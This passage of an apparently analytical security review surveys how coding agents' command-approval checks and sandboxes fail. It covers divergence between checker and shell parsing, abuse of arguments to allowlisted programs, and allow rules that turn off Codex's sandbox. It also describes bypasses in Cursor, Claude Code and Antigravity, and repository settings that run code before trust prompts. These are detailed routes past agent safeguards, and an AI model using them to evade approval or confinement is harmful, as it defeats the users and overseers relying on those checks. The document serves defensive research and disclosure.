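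Training could still make such attacks rarer. Claude Code caught the jqwik instruction, and tests commissioned by Anthropic found very low success rates for injections, though the attacks were tuned to an older model. But an attacker who poisons a popular library can target everyone who checks it, so even a low success rate could produce victims.

AI Now recommends keeping untrusted data away from any agent that can execute code or reach security-critical systems, including its own host. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that training will not remove the problem, but does not accept that the problem undermines the use of AI for defence. He blames setups that give one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier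 as a safeguard. He wants to separate these three things.

Mahammadli's narrower claim fits the evidence better. The README attack needed an agent that could run programs and would have achieved little against one that could only read. AI Now objects that sandboxes are not completely secure and cites two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, but it did not attempt an escape in its demonstration.

Separating these powers makes it harder for an agent to confirm a suspected bug, because it can't run the library. Planted text could still lead a read-only agent to declare a malicious library safe. AI Now's warning therefore also covers agents that can't run anything but whose output informs security decisions.

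## Approval checks that read a command differently from the shell

When a coding agent proposes a command, the approval check must work out what the command would do, usually from its text alone. The check splits the text into separate commands and applies its approval rules to them. If the rules allow them, the agent passes the original text to a shell, which splits it again using its own syntax rules. All eight agents in Li's *ParseGap* study work this way.

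The design is safe only if both readings agree, and shell syntax makes that difficult. Before a shell runs a command, it removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any nested commands to insert their output. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of open-source agents, points out that many filters look for dangerous patterns before any of this happens. For example, the shell ignores an empty pair of quotation marks in the middle of a command's name, but a filter searching the raw text for that name will not find it.

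A disguised command name matches neither an allowlist nor a denylist. A tool with only a denylist then runs the command, while one with an allowlist asks the user about it first. To get past an allowlist, an attacker has to hide a forbidden command inside or behind a permitted one.

### How ParseGap defines and tests a check

Li describes an approval check as a parser, a set of rules and a confinement setting. For a command string *s*, the decision is

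δ(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*)),

which comes out as allow, ask or deny. If the result is "allow", the agent passes *s* itself to the shell, so the shell never uses the parsed version that the rules approved. The confinement setting determines which sandbox, if any, the shell runs in, and the check may choose it.

A command *s* is a violation only if the check allowed it and running it in Bash without a sandbox has at least one effect that the test policy forbids. Only starting a program and making a lasting change to a file count as effects. A command that looks dangerous but does nothing is not a violation, and neither is one that the check refers to the user for approval. Li also leaves out confidentiality, so using a permitted program to read an SSH key would not count.

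Li sorts violations by where the check and the execution diverge:

- **Parsing:** the checker and Bash disagree about which commands the text contains.
- **The program's arguments:** they agree on the commands, but an approved program does something forbidden because of its arguments, variables set alongside it or redirected output.
- **Confinement:** approving the command removes a sandbox that would have prevented the effect.

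Li ran each command string through the vendor's unmodified checker, then ran it in GNU Bash 5.2 inside a Linux container without network access. Li recorded which programs started and which files changed, and reset the workspace before every run. The main test policy was read-only and allowed 18 inspection programs such as `ls` and `cat`, six read-only Git commands, and limited uses of `find` and `sed`.

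The attack cases came from six sets, including attacks from published advisories, combinations of shell grammar and thousands of automatically mutated commands. Li kept the 4,174 cases that had a forbidden effect when run. That total probably overstates the variety of attacks, because Li did not remove duplicates between sets.

The failures have 17 root causes when grouped by the code responsible. Seven are parsing faults, and one is in how a product combines its rules. Another seven involve arguments, redirected output, confinement or a classifier, and the last two are permissive defaults in headless mode. The results apply to Linux and Bash. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated benchmarking, and the eight tools do not include Cursor or Claude Code.

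### Advisories since July 2025

Li also counted 171 public advisories about bypassing shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream products, including Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex CLI. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes requests through messaging apps and can run commands on the user's machine.

OpenClaw's share of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws in it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project gained over 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its January 2026 relaunch, before it had a mature process for handling security reports. The paper covers 470 advisories of all kinds filed by mid-April, 73 of them from a single coordinated audit. Other projects may have fewer advisories because fewer people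 tested them.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of the 470 advisories to the component that decides which commands may run, and trace this concentration to a faulty design assumption that a command's text reveals what it will do. They examine three flaws that OpenClaw patched between 22 and 24 February 2026. In one, the checker mishandled a command split across two lines and missed another command nested inside it. In another, the denylist contained the full name of a dangerous option, but the program also accepted an abbreviation.

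The remaining flaw involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many tools, including a shell. If a user chose "always allow" for a command that used BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw saved permission for BusyBox as a whole. Later commands could run anything through that shell without approval. OpenClaw's developers had to write a new module to fix this, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as evidence that the original design assumed a fixed set of ways to launch a program.

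Similar reports were still appearing in October 2026. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five advisories published within four days. In each case, the agent checked something other than what it then ran. In Mistral Vibe before version 2.25.4, a hidden command could get past approval, and updating fixes the problem. Roo Code could automatically approve a forbidden command in every version up to 3.54.0. Its developers have ended the project, so no fix is coming, and Cornelißen advises users to switch to another tool.

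### A command the parser missed

Li tested Mistral Vibe 3.1.4, which is newer than that fix, and found another way to hide a command from its approval check. The fault is in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source library that turns shell text into a tree of commands and arguments. For certain two-line inputs, Bash runs two commands, but the library identifies only one and treats the other as part of that command's arguments. If the identified command is harmless, such as `echo`, the check approves the whole input.

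Mistral Vibe has a denylist, 15 sets of restrictions for particular programs and a check for paths outside the workspace. None of these caught the hidden command, because they all depend on the syntax tree and the command was missing from it. Gemini CLI 0.70.0 also uses tree-sitter-bash and failed in the same way, even when Li added a high-priority rule forbidding the hidden command. OpenCode and Qwen Code use the library too, but Li names only Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI as affected.

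A shared parser is still a reasonable choice. Shell grammar is difficult enough that a vendor writing its own parser would probably make more mistakes, and the products with the highest allow rates in Li's syntax tests, except Qwen Code, do not use this library. But one mistake in the library can affect products from several companies, and users are protected only after its maintainers fix the mistake and each company ships the new version.

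Li included the flaw in the November 2026 reports, which also went to Google, Mistral and the library's maintainers. Li withheld the exact input because there was no patch yet. The disclosure window ends on 20 February 2027. Li found other parsing faults in Roo Code, Cline, Gemini CLI and Continue. The faults in Roo Code and Continue will probably remain, since neither project is still active.

### How Qwen Code turned "ask" into "allow"

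In Qwen Code 0.28.3, the shell tool's default check correctly detected that one command was nested inside another and returned "ask". A later step combined that result with the user's own rules, and it let an allow rule override an "ask", though not a "deny". If the user had allowed the outer command, Qwen Code ran the whole text without prompting the user or checking the nested command again.

An allow rule should override some prompts, since a user who allows `cat` no longer wants to be asked about it. But this prompt appeared because of the nested command, which the user had not approved. Qwen Code's later step apparently treated the warning like any other request for permission.

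Continue handles nested commands more sensibly. According to Adversa AI, it checks the inner command by the same rules and never treats the outer command more permissively than the inner one, so if the inner command needs approval, the whole command does too.

Li attributes most of Qwen Code's poor results to this one flaw. Under the read-only policy, the check allowed 63.6% of the 33 attacks taken from published advisories and 43.3% of the 968 attacks built from templates. Li reported this flaw privately too, and withheld the triggering configuration because no fix existed when the paper appeared.

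### Parsing accuracy and interruptions

Li's syntax suite contains 405 commands that combine features of shell grammar to get forbidden effects past a check. The products allowed between 1.5% and 55.8% of them. The table compares those results with how each check handled ordinary commands under the read-only policy.

| Product | Syntax attacks allowed (of 405) | Harmless read-only commands interrupted (of 161) | Other ordinary commands allowed (of 316) |
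|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 2.5% | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 1.9% | 53 |
| Cline | 44.0% | 0%, under a looser policy | 219, under a looser policy |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 3.7% | 39 |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 2.5% | 48 |
| Continue | 3.7% | 11.2% | 18 |
| Codex CLI | 3.0% | 23.0% | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 17.4% | 2 |

The last column counts commands that did more than read, which the read-only policy should have stopped. Cline's figures for ordinary commands come from its standard check, which Li could not match to the policy used for the other tools.

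On the syntax suite, stricter checks only sometimes interrupted people more. Roo Code and OpenCode interrupted the same number of harmless commands, but Roo Code allowed about 15 times as many syntax attacks. Gemini CLI interrupted fewer than 5% of harmless commands and allowed fewer than 5% of attacks. Better parsing can evidently stop most of these attacks without many extra prompts.

Codex and Mistral Vibe asked for approval far more often than OpenCode but allowed only slightly fewer syntax attacks. They were better at catching ordinary commands that did more than read. These commands were not written to confuse a parser, so much of the difference probably comes from how each check treats arguments and unfamiliar programs. Codex's rules accept only plain words joined by a few basic operators, which would explain many of its approval prompts.

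The low percentages do not measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can test commands against a downloaded copy of the product and use whichever one works. Mistral Vibe allowed the smallest share of the syntax suite, but it was also one of the two products affected by the hidden-command flaw, which would be enough for an attacker who knew about it.

A configuration that relies more on a denylist appears to be weaker. When Li combined a broad allowlist with rules against particular programs, the allow rate on the 968 template attacks rose from 4.2% to 22.3% for Gemini CLI and from 9.3% to 36.4% for OpenCode. But Li still judged the commands by the stricter read-only standard, so the higher figures include some commands that the looser policy may have been meant to allow.

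### A second survey of open-source agents

Adversa AI, a security company, tested eleven open-source agents in versions current around May 2026 and concluded that ten were exploitable. Only five of the ten had a check that let through at least some disguised or destructive commands. Three others did not check the command text at all, and two relied on a container that users can switch off.

OpenCode's check let through all 16 of Adversa AI's attack cases but only 3.7% of Li's syntax suite. These results are less contradictory than they look, because both the versions and the tests differed. Adversa AI tested whether disguised commands got past patterns meant to catch them, which is where a denylist is weakest, while Li's read-only policy relied on an allowlist.

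Both surveys suggest that Continue's parser is comparatively good. In Adversa AI's tests, none of 21 attempts to bypass it ran without permission. The drawback is more permission prompts, including for harmless commands that use a variable for the user's home folder or create a folder named after today's date. Adversa AI also acknowledges that Continue can miss a command nested inside a quoted argument.

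Much of this protection depended on someone answering the prompts. In the command-line version's automatic mode, Continue silently approved commands that would otherwise have needed permission, and 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run. The other six matched a short list of commands that Continue blocks in every mode.

### Cursor's shell built-ins

At least three allowlist flaws in Cursor have been publicly disclosed since August 2025. MITRE (2025) records that versions before 1.3 could run a command that was not on the allowlist if it was nested inside another command. Cursor fixed this in 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another flaw, CVE-2025-62354, in versions from 1.3.4 up to, but not including, 2.0. An attacker could hide a command inside an allowed one by using a shell feature that expands a bracketed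 list into separate words.

CVE-2026-22708 let some commands run in Cursor without approval, even when the user's allowlist was empty. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that, in addition to the allowlist, Cursor had a server-side check that looked for executable programs. Some commands, known as built-ins, are part of the shell and have no program file of their own. The check treated several of these as safe, so Cursor ran them without asking the user.

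Some of these built-ins change environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One of them sets the program that displays Git's output. An injected instruction could make the agent change that variable without a prompt and then propose `git branch`, which normally lists a project's branches. The user would see a harmless command and approve it, but Git would start the attacker's program to display the result. If `git` was already on the allowlist, no prompt would appear.

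Reading the prompt in this attack more carefully would not have helped the user, because it showed the command accurately but not the change that Cursor had made earlier without asking. Lisichkin also found versions that did not require the user to approve any command. They combined a shell built-in with unusual syntax to write to a file or run a program directly.

ParseGap's method would probably have missed the version that changes Git's settings. Setting a variable doesn't start a program or change a file, so on its own it has no effect that Li counts. Li also assumes that the environment the later Git command inherits is trustworthy. This is a sensible limit when testing individual commands, but agents run many commands in a row, and an earlier one can change what a later one does.

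MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) lists every Cursor version before 2.3 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. The flaw affected agents running in Auto-Run Mode with the allowlist enabled. Lisichkin reported it on 11 August 2025. Cursor described the problem as a "systemic issue" in September and released the fix in January 2026. Cursor now requires approval for any command that its server-side parser cannot classify.

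That fix is better than adding each dangerous built-in to a list, because it also covers commands that Cursor's developers did not think of. But it works only if the parser detects input it cannot interpret. It would not catch the tree-sitter-bash flaw in Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, where the parser returned a wrong result that looked normal.

### Whether allowlists are worth keeping

Lisichkin wants the industry to abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. He argues that allowlists make attacks on environment variables easier because they automatically approve the familiar commands that trigger these attacks. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, makes a similar case but sees some use for allowlists in reducing prompts.

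Docker's position is more convincing. Past bypasses are good evidence against relying on an allowlist to stop an attacker, and Cursor's documentation now says its allowlist is "not a security guarantee". But a list of harmless commands is still useful if something else limits the damage. Isolation has gaps too. Docker acknowledges that an agent in its sandbox can still change Git hooks in the workspace and use the developer's SSH access, though it can't copy the key.

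Li instead proposes keeping the check but having the program run the parsed commands directly, without passing the original text to a shell. That would fix the hidden-command flaw, although a correctly parsed command can still do harm through its arguments.

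## Approved commands that do more than their names suggest

An approval check can split a command correctly and still approve something harmful, because many programs that normally just display text can also do other things. `sort` prints the lines of a file in order, but one of its options saves the result to a file instead. `sed`, a text-editing program, has a small command language that can start a shell. A program's behavior depends on its arguments, the options and file names that follow its name. The shell passes these to the program without interpreting them, and the program reads them by its own rules.

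Someone who puts `sort` on an allowlist is probably thinking only of its normal use. If the tool checks only the program's name, it also approves every other use.

### `uniq` and its second file name

Li's read-only test policy allows `uniq`, which prints a file without its adjacent repeated lines. In Li's published example, the agent proposes a `uniq` command with two file names: the project's README and a file outside the workspace.

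Codex's approval check compared the start of the command with the user's allow rules, found a match for `uniq` and approved the command without considering the second file name. Bash split the text the same way and passed both file names to `uniq`. As the POSIX standard for command-line tools specifies, `uniq` writes its output to the second file, so it created that file outside the workspace. The policy was supposed to allow only reading, but the command could still write a file even though Codex, Bash and `uniq` each worked according to its own rules.

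Six of the eight products approved this command. Continue and Mistral Vibe did not. Mistral Vibe withheld approval because a separate check detected a path outside the workspace. But when Li put the path inside a `sed` script, seven products approved the command, including Mistral Vibe.

### Results on 55 cases

Li used manual pages to write 57 commands that exploit less familiar features of programs on the allowlist. When Li ran them in Bash, 55 did something the read-only policy forbids. The set includes 18 commands that make the approved program start another program.

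| Product and version | Allowed, of all 55 | Allowed, of the 18 that start another program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code 0.28.3 | 47 | 12 |
| Cline, code of 12 November 2026 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini CLI 0.70.0 | 41 | 10 |
| OpenCode, code of 12 November 2026 | 41 | 10 |
| Roo Code 3.54.0 | 41 | 10 |
| Codex CLI 0.171.0 | 39 | 8 |
| Mistral Vibe 3.1.4 | 20 | 7 |
| Continue, code of 12 November 2026 | 9 | not recorded |

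Some of these commands had an argument naming an output file, and others had an option naming a program to run. A third group set an environment variable at the start of the command, which changed how the approved program behaved.

Parsing shell syntax well did not help much against attacks that use the arguments of approved commands. Codex and Gemini CLI allowed 4% or less of the attacks built from shell syntax, but more than 70% of the argument attacks. An early version of Li's replacement check, which bypasses the shell, still allowed 32 of the 55 argument attacks because it had no rules about arguments.

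Frequent prompts did not help much either. Codex interrupted users for more harmless commands than any other product and still allowed 39 cases. Continue interrupted about half as often and allowed only 9, so a check can handle command arguments much better without prompting users more often.

Mistral Vibe's denylist of arguments, which has 15 sets of restrictions for particular programs, probably explains much of its lead over the other six, but it still missed 20 cases. Such a list blocks only the dangerous arguments that the vendor has noticed, and common command-line programs have hundreds of options.

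Like the counts from the syntax suite, these are not success rates for real attacks. They also apply only if the user has allowed the programs by name.

### The Codex allow rule that removes the sandbox

In Codex CLI 0.171.0, an approval could turn off the sandbox, which should limit the damage when an approval check makes this kind of mistake.

Li describes a developer who starts Codex in read-only mode, in which the sandbox blocks writes. The developer adds rules that allow `uniq` and `sed`, and another that forbids `touch`, a program that creates files. If every part of a proposed command matches an allow rule, Codex runs the command without a sandbox. The developer wanted to avoid a few prompts for harmless commands, but the allow rules gave those commands more power than they would otherwise have had.

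When Li ran the 55 cases inside Codex's read-only sandbox without any allow rules, none made a lasting change to a file. With the allow rules in place, 39 of the 55 would run outside the sandbox, as would 7 of 33 attacks from published advisories and 15 of 28 commands that alter the workspace.

Li worked out these figures from the approval check's decisions and did not run every case through the whole product, but the live trials support them. In ten successful runs, five with each of two models, Codex never started its sandbox. In one of the commands, an approved `sed` started a shell, which then ran the forbidden `touch`. Li checked only for changed files when testing the sandbox, so its perfect score doesn't rule out that a program started inside it without changing any.

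Li counts the behaviour as a defect, but OpenAI had documented it. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Rules* defines the decision `allow` as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." OpenAI (2026) says it uses such rules internally for common commands that it considers benign. Its examples let Codex view pull requests on GitHub and inspect resources in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. These commands need a network connection, which the sandbox normally blocks, so it makes sense to exempt them. Elsewhere, OpenAI presents rules as a way to make a specific exception when a workflow needs one.

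That explains the design, but the design doesn't suit `uniq`, which works fine inside a sandbox. None of the three documented rule decisions (allow, prompt and forbid) means "run this without asking, but keep the sandbox on". A developer who has chosen read-only mode could reasonably expect an allow rule to mean that.

Users can also end up with these rules without writing a rules file. According to OpenAI, when someone adds a command to the allowlist from Codex's terminal interface, Codex saves the rule in their user settings so that future runs can skip the prompt. A rule that someone accepted while working on their own code could therefore still apply when they open a stranger's project. Codex sometimes proposes rules, and OpenAI advises users to review them carefully.

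Even a careful user can't easily write a rule that excludes the dangerous arguments, because Codex rules match a command word by word from the beginning. For example, a rule that forbids `sort` followed immediately by its output option would not match if the option came after the file name.

Li included the finding in the November 2026 report to OpenAI, and the preprint mentions no reply or fixed version. Until a fix is released, it is safest to write allow rules only for commands that need to run outside the sandbox.

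### Live trials with rules switched on

Most of these results come from testing each approval check by itself. To see whether the failures also occur in complete products, Li had two models operate seven of the agents with restrictions switched on, such as an allowlist, a denylist or a read-only mode. Continue is not among the seven because Li tested it live only in its permissive headless mode.

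The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Product | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | What happened in the other trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Gemini CLI | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Qwen Code | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | A rule about editing files blocked the command |
| Roo Code | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | The model refused once |
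| Mistral Vibe | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | The product asked for approval twice |
| OpenCode | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | The model refused twice |
| Cline | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | The model refused three times |

In six of DeepSeek's nine misses, the model refused and never called the shell. In two more, it wrapped the test command in another command, and Mistral Vibe asked for approval. Qwen Code blocked the command in the remaining miss and in the only miss for OpenAI's model. The products therefore stopped 4 of the 60 commands that the models tried to run.

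Li also ran 23 control trials with each model, some with harmless commands and others with plainly forbidden ones. Every product handled them as expected, which shows that the checks were on. The products could enforce a simple rule but failed to stop commands that got around it.

The trials were meant to confirm weaknesses that Li had already found, so the high success rates are less surprising than they look. The rates also combine several kinds of failure. The Codex trials exploited command arguments and the missing sandbox, while the trials of Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and Qwen Code included the parsing and rule faults Li found in them. As in the trials of permissive modes, the commands came from Li's prompts, not from planted text.

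Qwen Code's approval check did worst on the 55 cases, but its rule about editing files blocked a `sort` command that would have written one. Evidently, a rule about what a command does to files can catch something that a rule about the program's name misses.

### GitPwned

In Li's tests, the allowlist was part of the test policy. Codex also had a built-in list of safe commands, on by default, with the same weakness. The list included `git show`, which normally displays a saved change to a project. Until February 2026, Codex ran `git show` outside the sandbox and without approval, whatever its arguments.

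*GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) shows how an attacker could use `git show` to run a program on the developer's machine. One option of the command sends its output to a file and another controls what the output contains, so together they let the attacker write chosen text to a file. Fogel used them to replace the project's Git configuration with one that names an outside program for comparing files. The next time anyone ran `git diff`, a routine command for reviewing changes, Git started that program with the user's full permissions.

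In Fogel's demonstration, a user asks Codex for help with a changelog and refers it to documentation that contains an injected instruction. Codex asks for approval before using `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network, but then runs the harmful `git show` command without asking for approval.

Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to follow the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse an instruction many times and then follow it, so security depends on whether anything else stops the command when the model complies. In this case nothing did. Fogel gives no success rate, and there would be fewer victims if the model almost always refused. But the argument is a sound reason to fix the allowlist, and OpenAI evidently agreed, since it rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity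 and paid a bounty.

OpenAI released the fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February 2026, four weeks after Fogel's report, so anyone with an older version should update. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and asks for approval if a command could do more than read. The entry describes other ways to abuse the old list of approved commands, including options that start an outside program directly. The flaw had no CVE when Mend.io last updated the entry in July 2026, and Cohen and colleagues listed it as awaiting one.

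The fix doesn't seem to cover a user's own rules. In Li's tests of version 0.171.0, with rules that allowed the usual read-only Git commands, `git show` was again one of the commands that had a forbidden effect outside the sandbox. A developer who allows `git show` by name may bring back much of the risk that OpenAI removed from the built-in list.

The sandbox's protection of the `.git` folder would not help, because it applies only to commands that run inside the sandbox.

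### Claude Code's read-only commands

Claude Code also had a built-in list of commands that it treated as read-only and ran without asking. Some arguments could make these commands dangerous, so Anthropic added text patterns meant to reject them. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to get past those patterns and run any command. RyotaK, an engineer at GMO Flatt Security, began investigating after Claude Code ran a command without approval even though the mode that skips permission checks was off.

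In three cases, the patterns missed something dangerous. The pattern for `sort` rejected the option that writes to a file but not the one that names a program to compress temporary data. The pattern for `man`, which displays manual pages, had a similar gap. The shell's `history` command could add text to a file that the shell runs whenever the user opens a new terminal.

Another pattern rejected the full name of a dangerous Git option, but Git also accepts abbreviations. OpenClaw had the same problem. An attacker could exploit `sed` without any unusual option by putting the harmful instruction in its editing script.

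Anthropic's pattern for `xargs`, a program that runs other programs, was already an allowlist that permitted only six harmless programs. It failed because it treated every option as taking a value, and some `xargs` options don't. It could therefore read a forbidden program's name as an option's value and the harmless word after it as the program. The flaw in the pattern for ripgrep, a search tool, also came from a mismatch in where one argument ended and the next began. The last of the eight used variables to hide a command from the check, which is a parsing failure.

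GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a copy of the advisory for these flaws, attributes them to errors in parsing shell commands. Parsing errors do explain some of them, but in at least five of RyotaK's eight cases a perfect shell parser would not have solved the problem, because the check also needed to account for what each program would do with its arguments.

In version 1.0.93 of Claude Code, Anthropic replaced the denylist of arguments with an allowlist and fixed all eight flaws. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every earlier version as affected. It rates the severity 9.8 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 8.7 under version 4. To exploit the flaws reliably, an attacker had to get text into Claude Code's context, for example through a file or web page. Users with automatic updates already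 had the fix when the advisory appeared on 3 December 2025.

RyotaK recommends allowlists for this kind of check. This is good advice because an option the vendor forgets then causes only an extra prompt. But the `xargs` case shows that even an allowlist fails if the check misidentifies which word is the program. Li's figures don't show how well the replacement works because the study did not include Claude Code.

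### Antigravity's file search

Arguments can cause the same trouble even when the agent never proposes a shell command, because some of its built-in tools run ordinary programs. Antigravity's file-search tool, for example, passed the agent's search pattern to the program `fd`.

Lisichkin found that Antigravity did not check the search pattern before passing it to `fd`. If the pattern began with a hyphen, `fd` treated it as an option, and one of `fd`'s options runs a chosen program on every file it finds. The attacker's instructions would have the agent create a file containing commands, which Antigravity allowed, and then search for that file with a pattern that made `fd` run it.

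The attack worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the most restrictive settings available. Antigravity did not treat a file search as a command. It ran the search tool before applying any of Secure Mode's restrictions, so those restrictions had no effect on the program the search started.

An attacker could put the injected instructions in a comment in a source file from a public repository. CyberScoop reported that an attacker could also deliver them through a compromised account connected to the agent, but Lisichkin's attack did not need one.

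Lisichkin reported the flaw to Google on 7 January 2026, and Google marked it as fixed on 28 February. He does not name the affected or fixed versions.

He concludes that vendors should isolate whatever their tools run instead of relying on input checks. The flaw only partly supports this, because Antigravity had skipped two standard precautions. It did not check that the pattern was a plausible file name, and it did not tell `fd` that no more options would follow. The second precaution would probably have stopped the attack. Secure Mode is stronger evidence for his conclusion. Google had applied the restrictions only to shell commands, although built-in tools could also start programs. If the sandbox had covered those programs too, it could have limited the damage even with the faulty search pattern.

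## Project configuration that runs when a repository is opened

A project's settings files can name programs, and coding agents often start those programs before the model has received any input. As with Cursor's task file, the programs then bypass the approval check. An attacker who controls the settings files may therefore not need to mislead the model or disguise a command.

### Why settings live in the repository

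Teams keep settings in the repository so that everyone works the same way. Claude Code, for example, reads `.claude/settings.json` from the project folder, so anyone who clones the project (copies it with Git) gets the team's settings along with the code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a Check Point Research report, describes some ordinary uses. A hook can tidy the code after every edit or block changes to production files, and a shared MCP server can give the whole team access to the same database.

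Hooks suit these jobs because they run every time, whatever the model outputs. But they run on the computer of whoever opens the project, with that person's permissions, so anyone who can commit a change to the settings file can run commands on a colleague's computer.

Settings files are a better place than code for a malicious colleague to hide an attack, because they can take effect when someone opens the project only to read it, whereas code must be run first. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers think of these files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

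### From program start to the first model turn

Four moments matter when a session begins:

1. The program starts and may gather information about the folder, for example by running Git to find the current branch.
2. It loads its settings, including any from the project.
3. It shows the trust prompt.
4. The user makes a request, and the first model turn begins.

Refusing the trust prompt cannot stop a project's command that has already run. If the command runs after the user accepts the prompt but before the first model turn, the user has at least given some consent, though vendors and researchers disagree about how much that consent covers.

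### Check Point's three findings in Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu first wrote a project settings file with a hook that opened the Calculator app at the start of a session. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected it to ask again before running the hook. Instead, Calculator opened as soon as they accepted the prompt.

The hook therefore ran after the trust prompt but before the first model turn. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* reproduces an advisory that makes the same criticism of the prompt, which did not explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic made the warning clearer, but a hook could still run once the user accepted.

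The new warning also covered MCP servers, so the researchers looked for a way to start one without any consent. Claude Code had settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, and a repository could approve its own servers by including those settings in the project's settings file. When the researchers tried this, Calculator opened while the trust prompt was still unanswered. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's approval before starting these servers, even if the project contains those settings.

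Finally, the researchers found that a project setting could change where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. When they redirected this traffic through their own proxy, they saw that Claude Code sent several requests before they could answer the trust prompt. Each request contained their full API key, the secret that gives access to an Anthropic account and determines who pays. An attacker could have collected a victim's key by putting the address of their own server in the project. Because this attack did not run a program on the victim's machine, limits on what commands can do would not have prevented it.

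Someone with a stolen key can do more than run up usage charges, because keys belonging to the same team can share an online file store. Anthropic's system blocked the researchers from downloading an uploaded file, but they used the key to have Claude make a copy, which they could download. They could also have deleted files. Teams that keep nothing in the store would mainly lose money. Anthropic fixed the flaw that exposed keys by delaying all network requests until the user accepts the trust prompt.

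Secondary accounts sometimes mix up the identifiers. This is how Check Point's timeline assigns them:

| Finding | Identifier | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks run without a clear warning | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| MCP servers start before consent | CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| API key leaves before consent | CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

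Check Point gives dates but no version numbers. Any version of Claude Code released since the start of 2026 should contain all three fixes.

### Codex and CVE-2025-61260

Check Point also found a similar flaw in Codex. According to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*, a repository could include an environment file (a list of variables that programs load at startup) that pointed Codex to a settings folder inside the project. Codex then started any MCP servers listed there without asking the user. This happened when Codex loaded its settings, the second moment in the timeline.

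An attacker could also have submitted a harmless server definition, waited for the team to accept it and then replaced it with a malicious one. Codex checked only that the entry existed, so it would not have detected the change.

Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 20 August in Codex version 0.23.0. That version stops environment files from redirecting Codex to a settings folder in the project, so anyone with an older version should update.

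### GitSpawn

Coding agents usually run Git when they start, to tell the model which branch the user is on and which files have changed. One of Git's performance settings names a helper program that Git runs whenever it checks for changed files. This setting can come from the repository's own `.git` folder. If an attacker has set it to a malicious command, the agent triggers that command just by checking which files have changed.

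Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published this attack on 1 September 2026 under the name GitSpawn, describing eight flaws in seven agents. The agent's own code starts Git, so the helper runs outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the timing varies by agent. In Claude Code and an agent called Hermes, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Alibaba's Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in xAI's Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

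GitSpawn cannot spread through cloning, the most common way of getting a stranger's code, because Git does not copy this part of a repository's configuration. The victim has to receive the project as a folder with the `.git` folder already inside, perhaps in a zip file or on a shared drive, which makes GitSpawn harder to spread than Check Point's attacks. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, notes that every demonstration in Manifold's post used a zip file. The attack still works against the people Heaton is worried about, who receive a project as a zip file and ask an agent to find out what it does.

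The table gives each agent's status when Manifold published, according to paddo and to grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*.

| Agent | Affected versions | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, startup check | Before 2.1.196 | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | 2.1.252 confirmed | Not fixed |
| Codex CLI | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
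| Cursor | No version given | Fixed, with no advisory found |
| Goose | Before 1.44.0 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | 0.22.3 confirmed | Not fixed |
| Grok Build | 1.0.13 confirmed | Not fixed |
| Hermes | 0.21.0 confirmed | Not fixed |

Some of the unfixed agents may have changed since. Qwen Code, for instance, had reached version 0.28.3 by the time Li ran tests in November.

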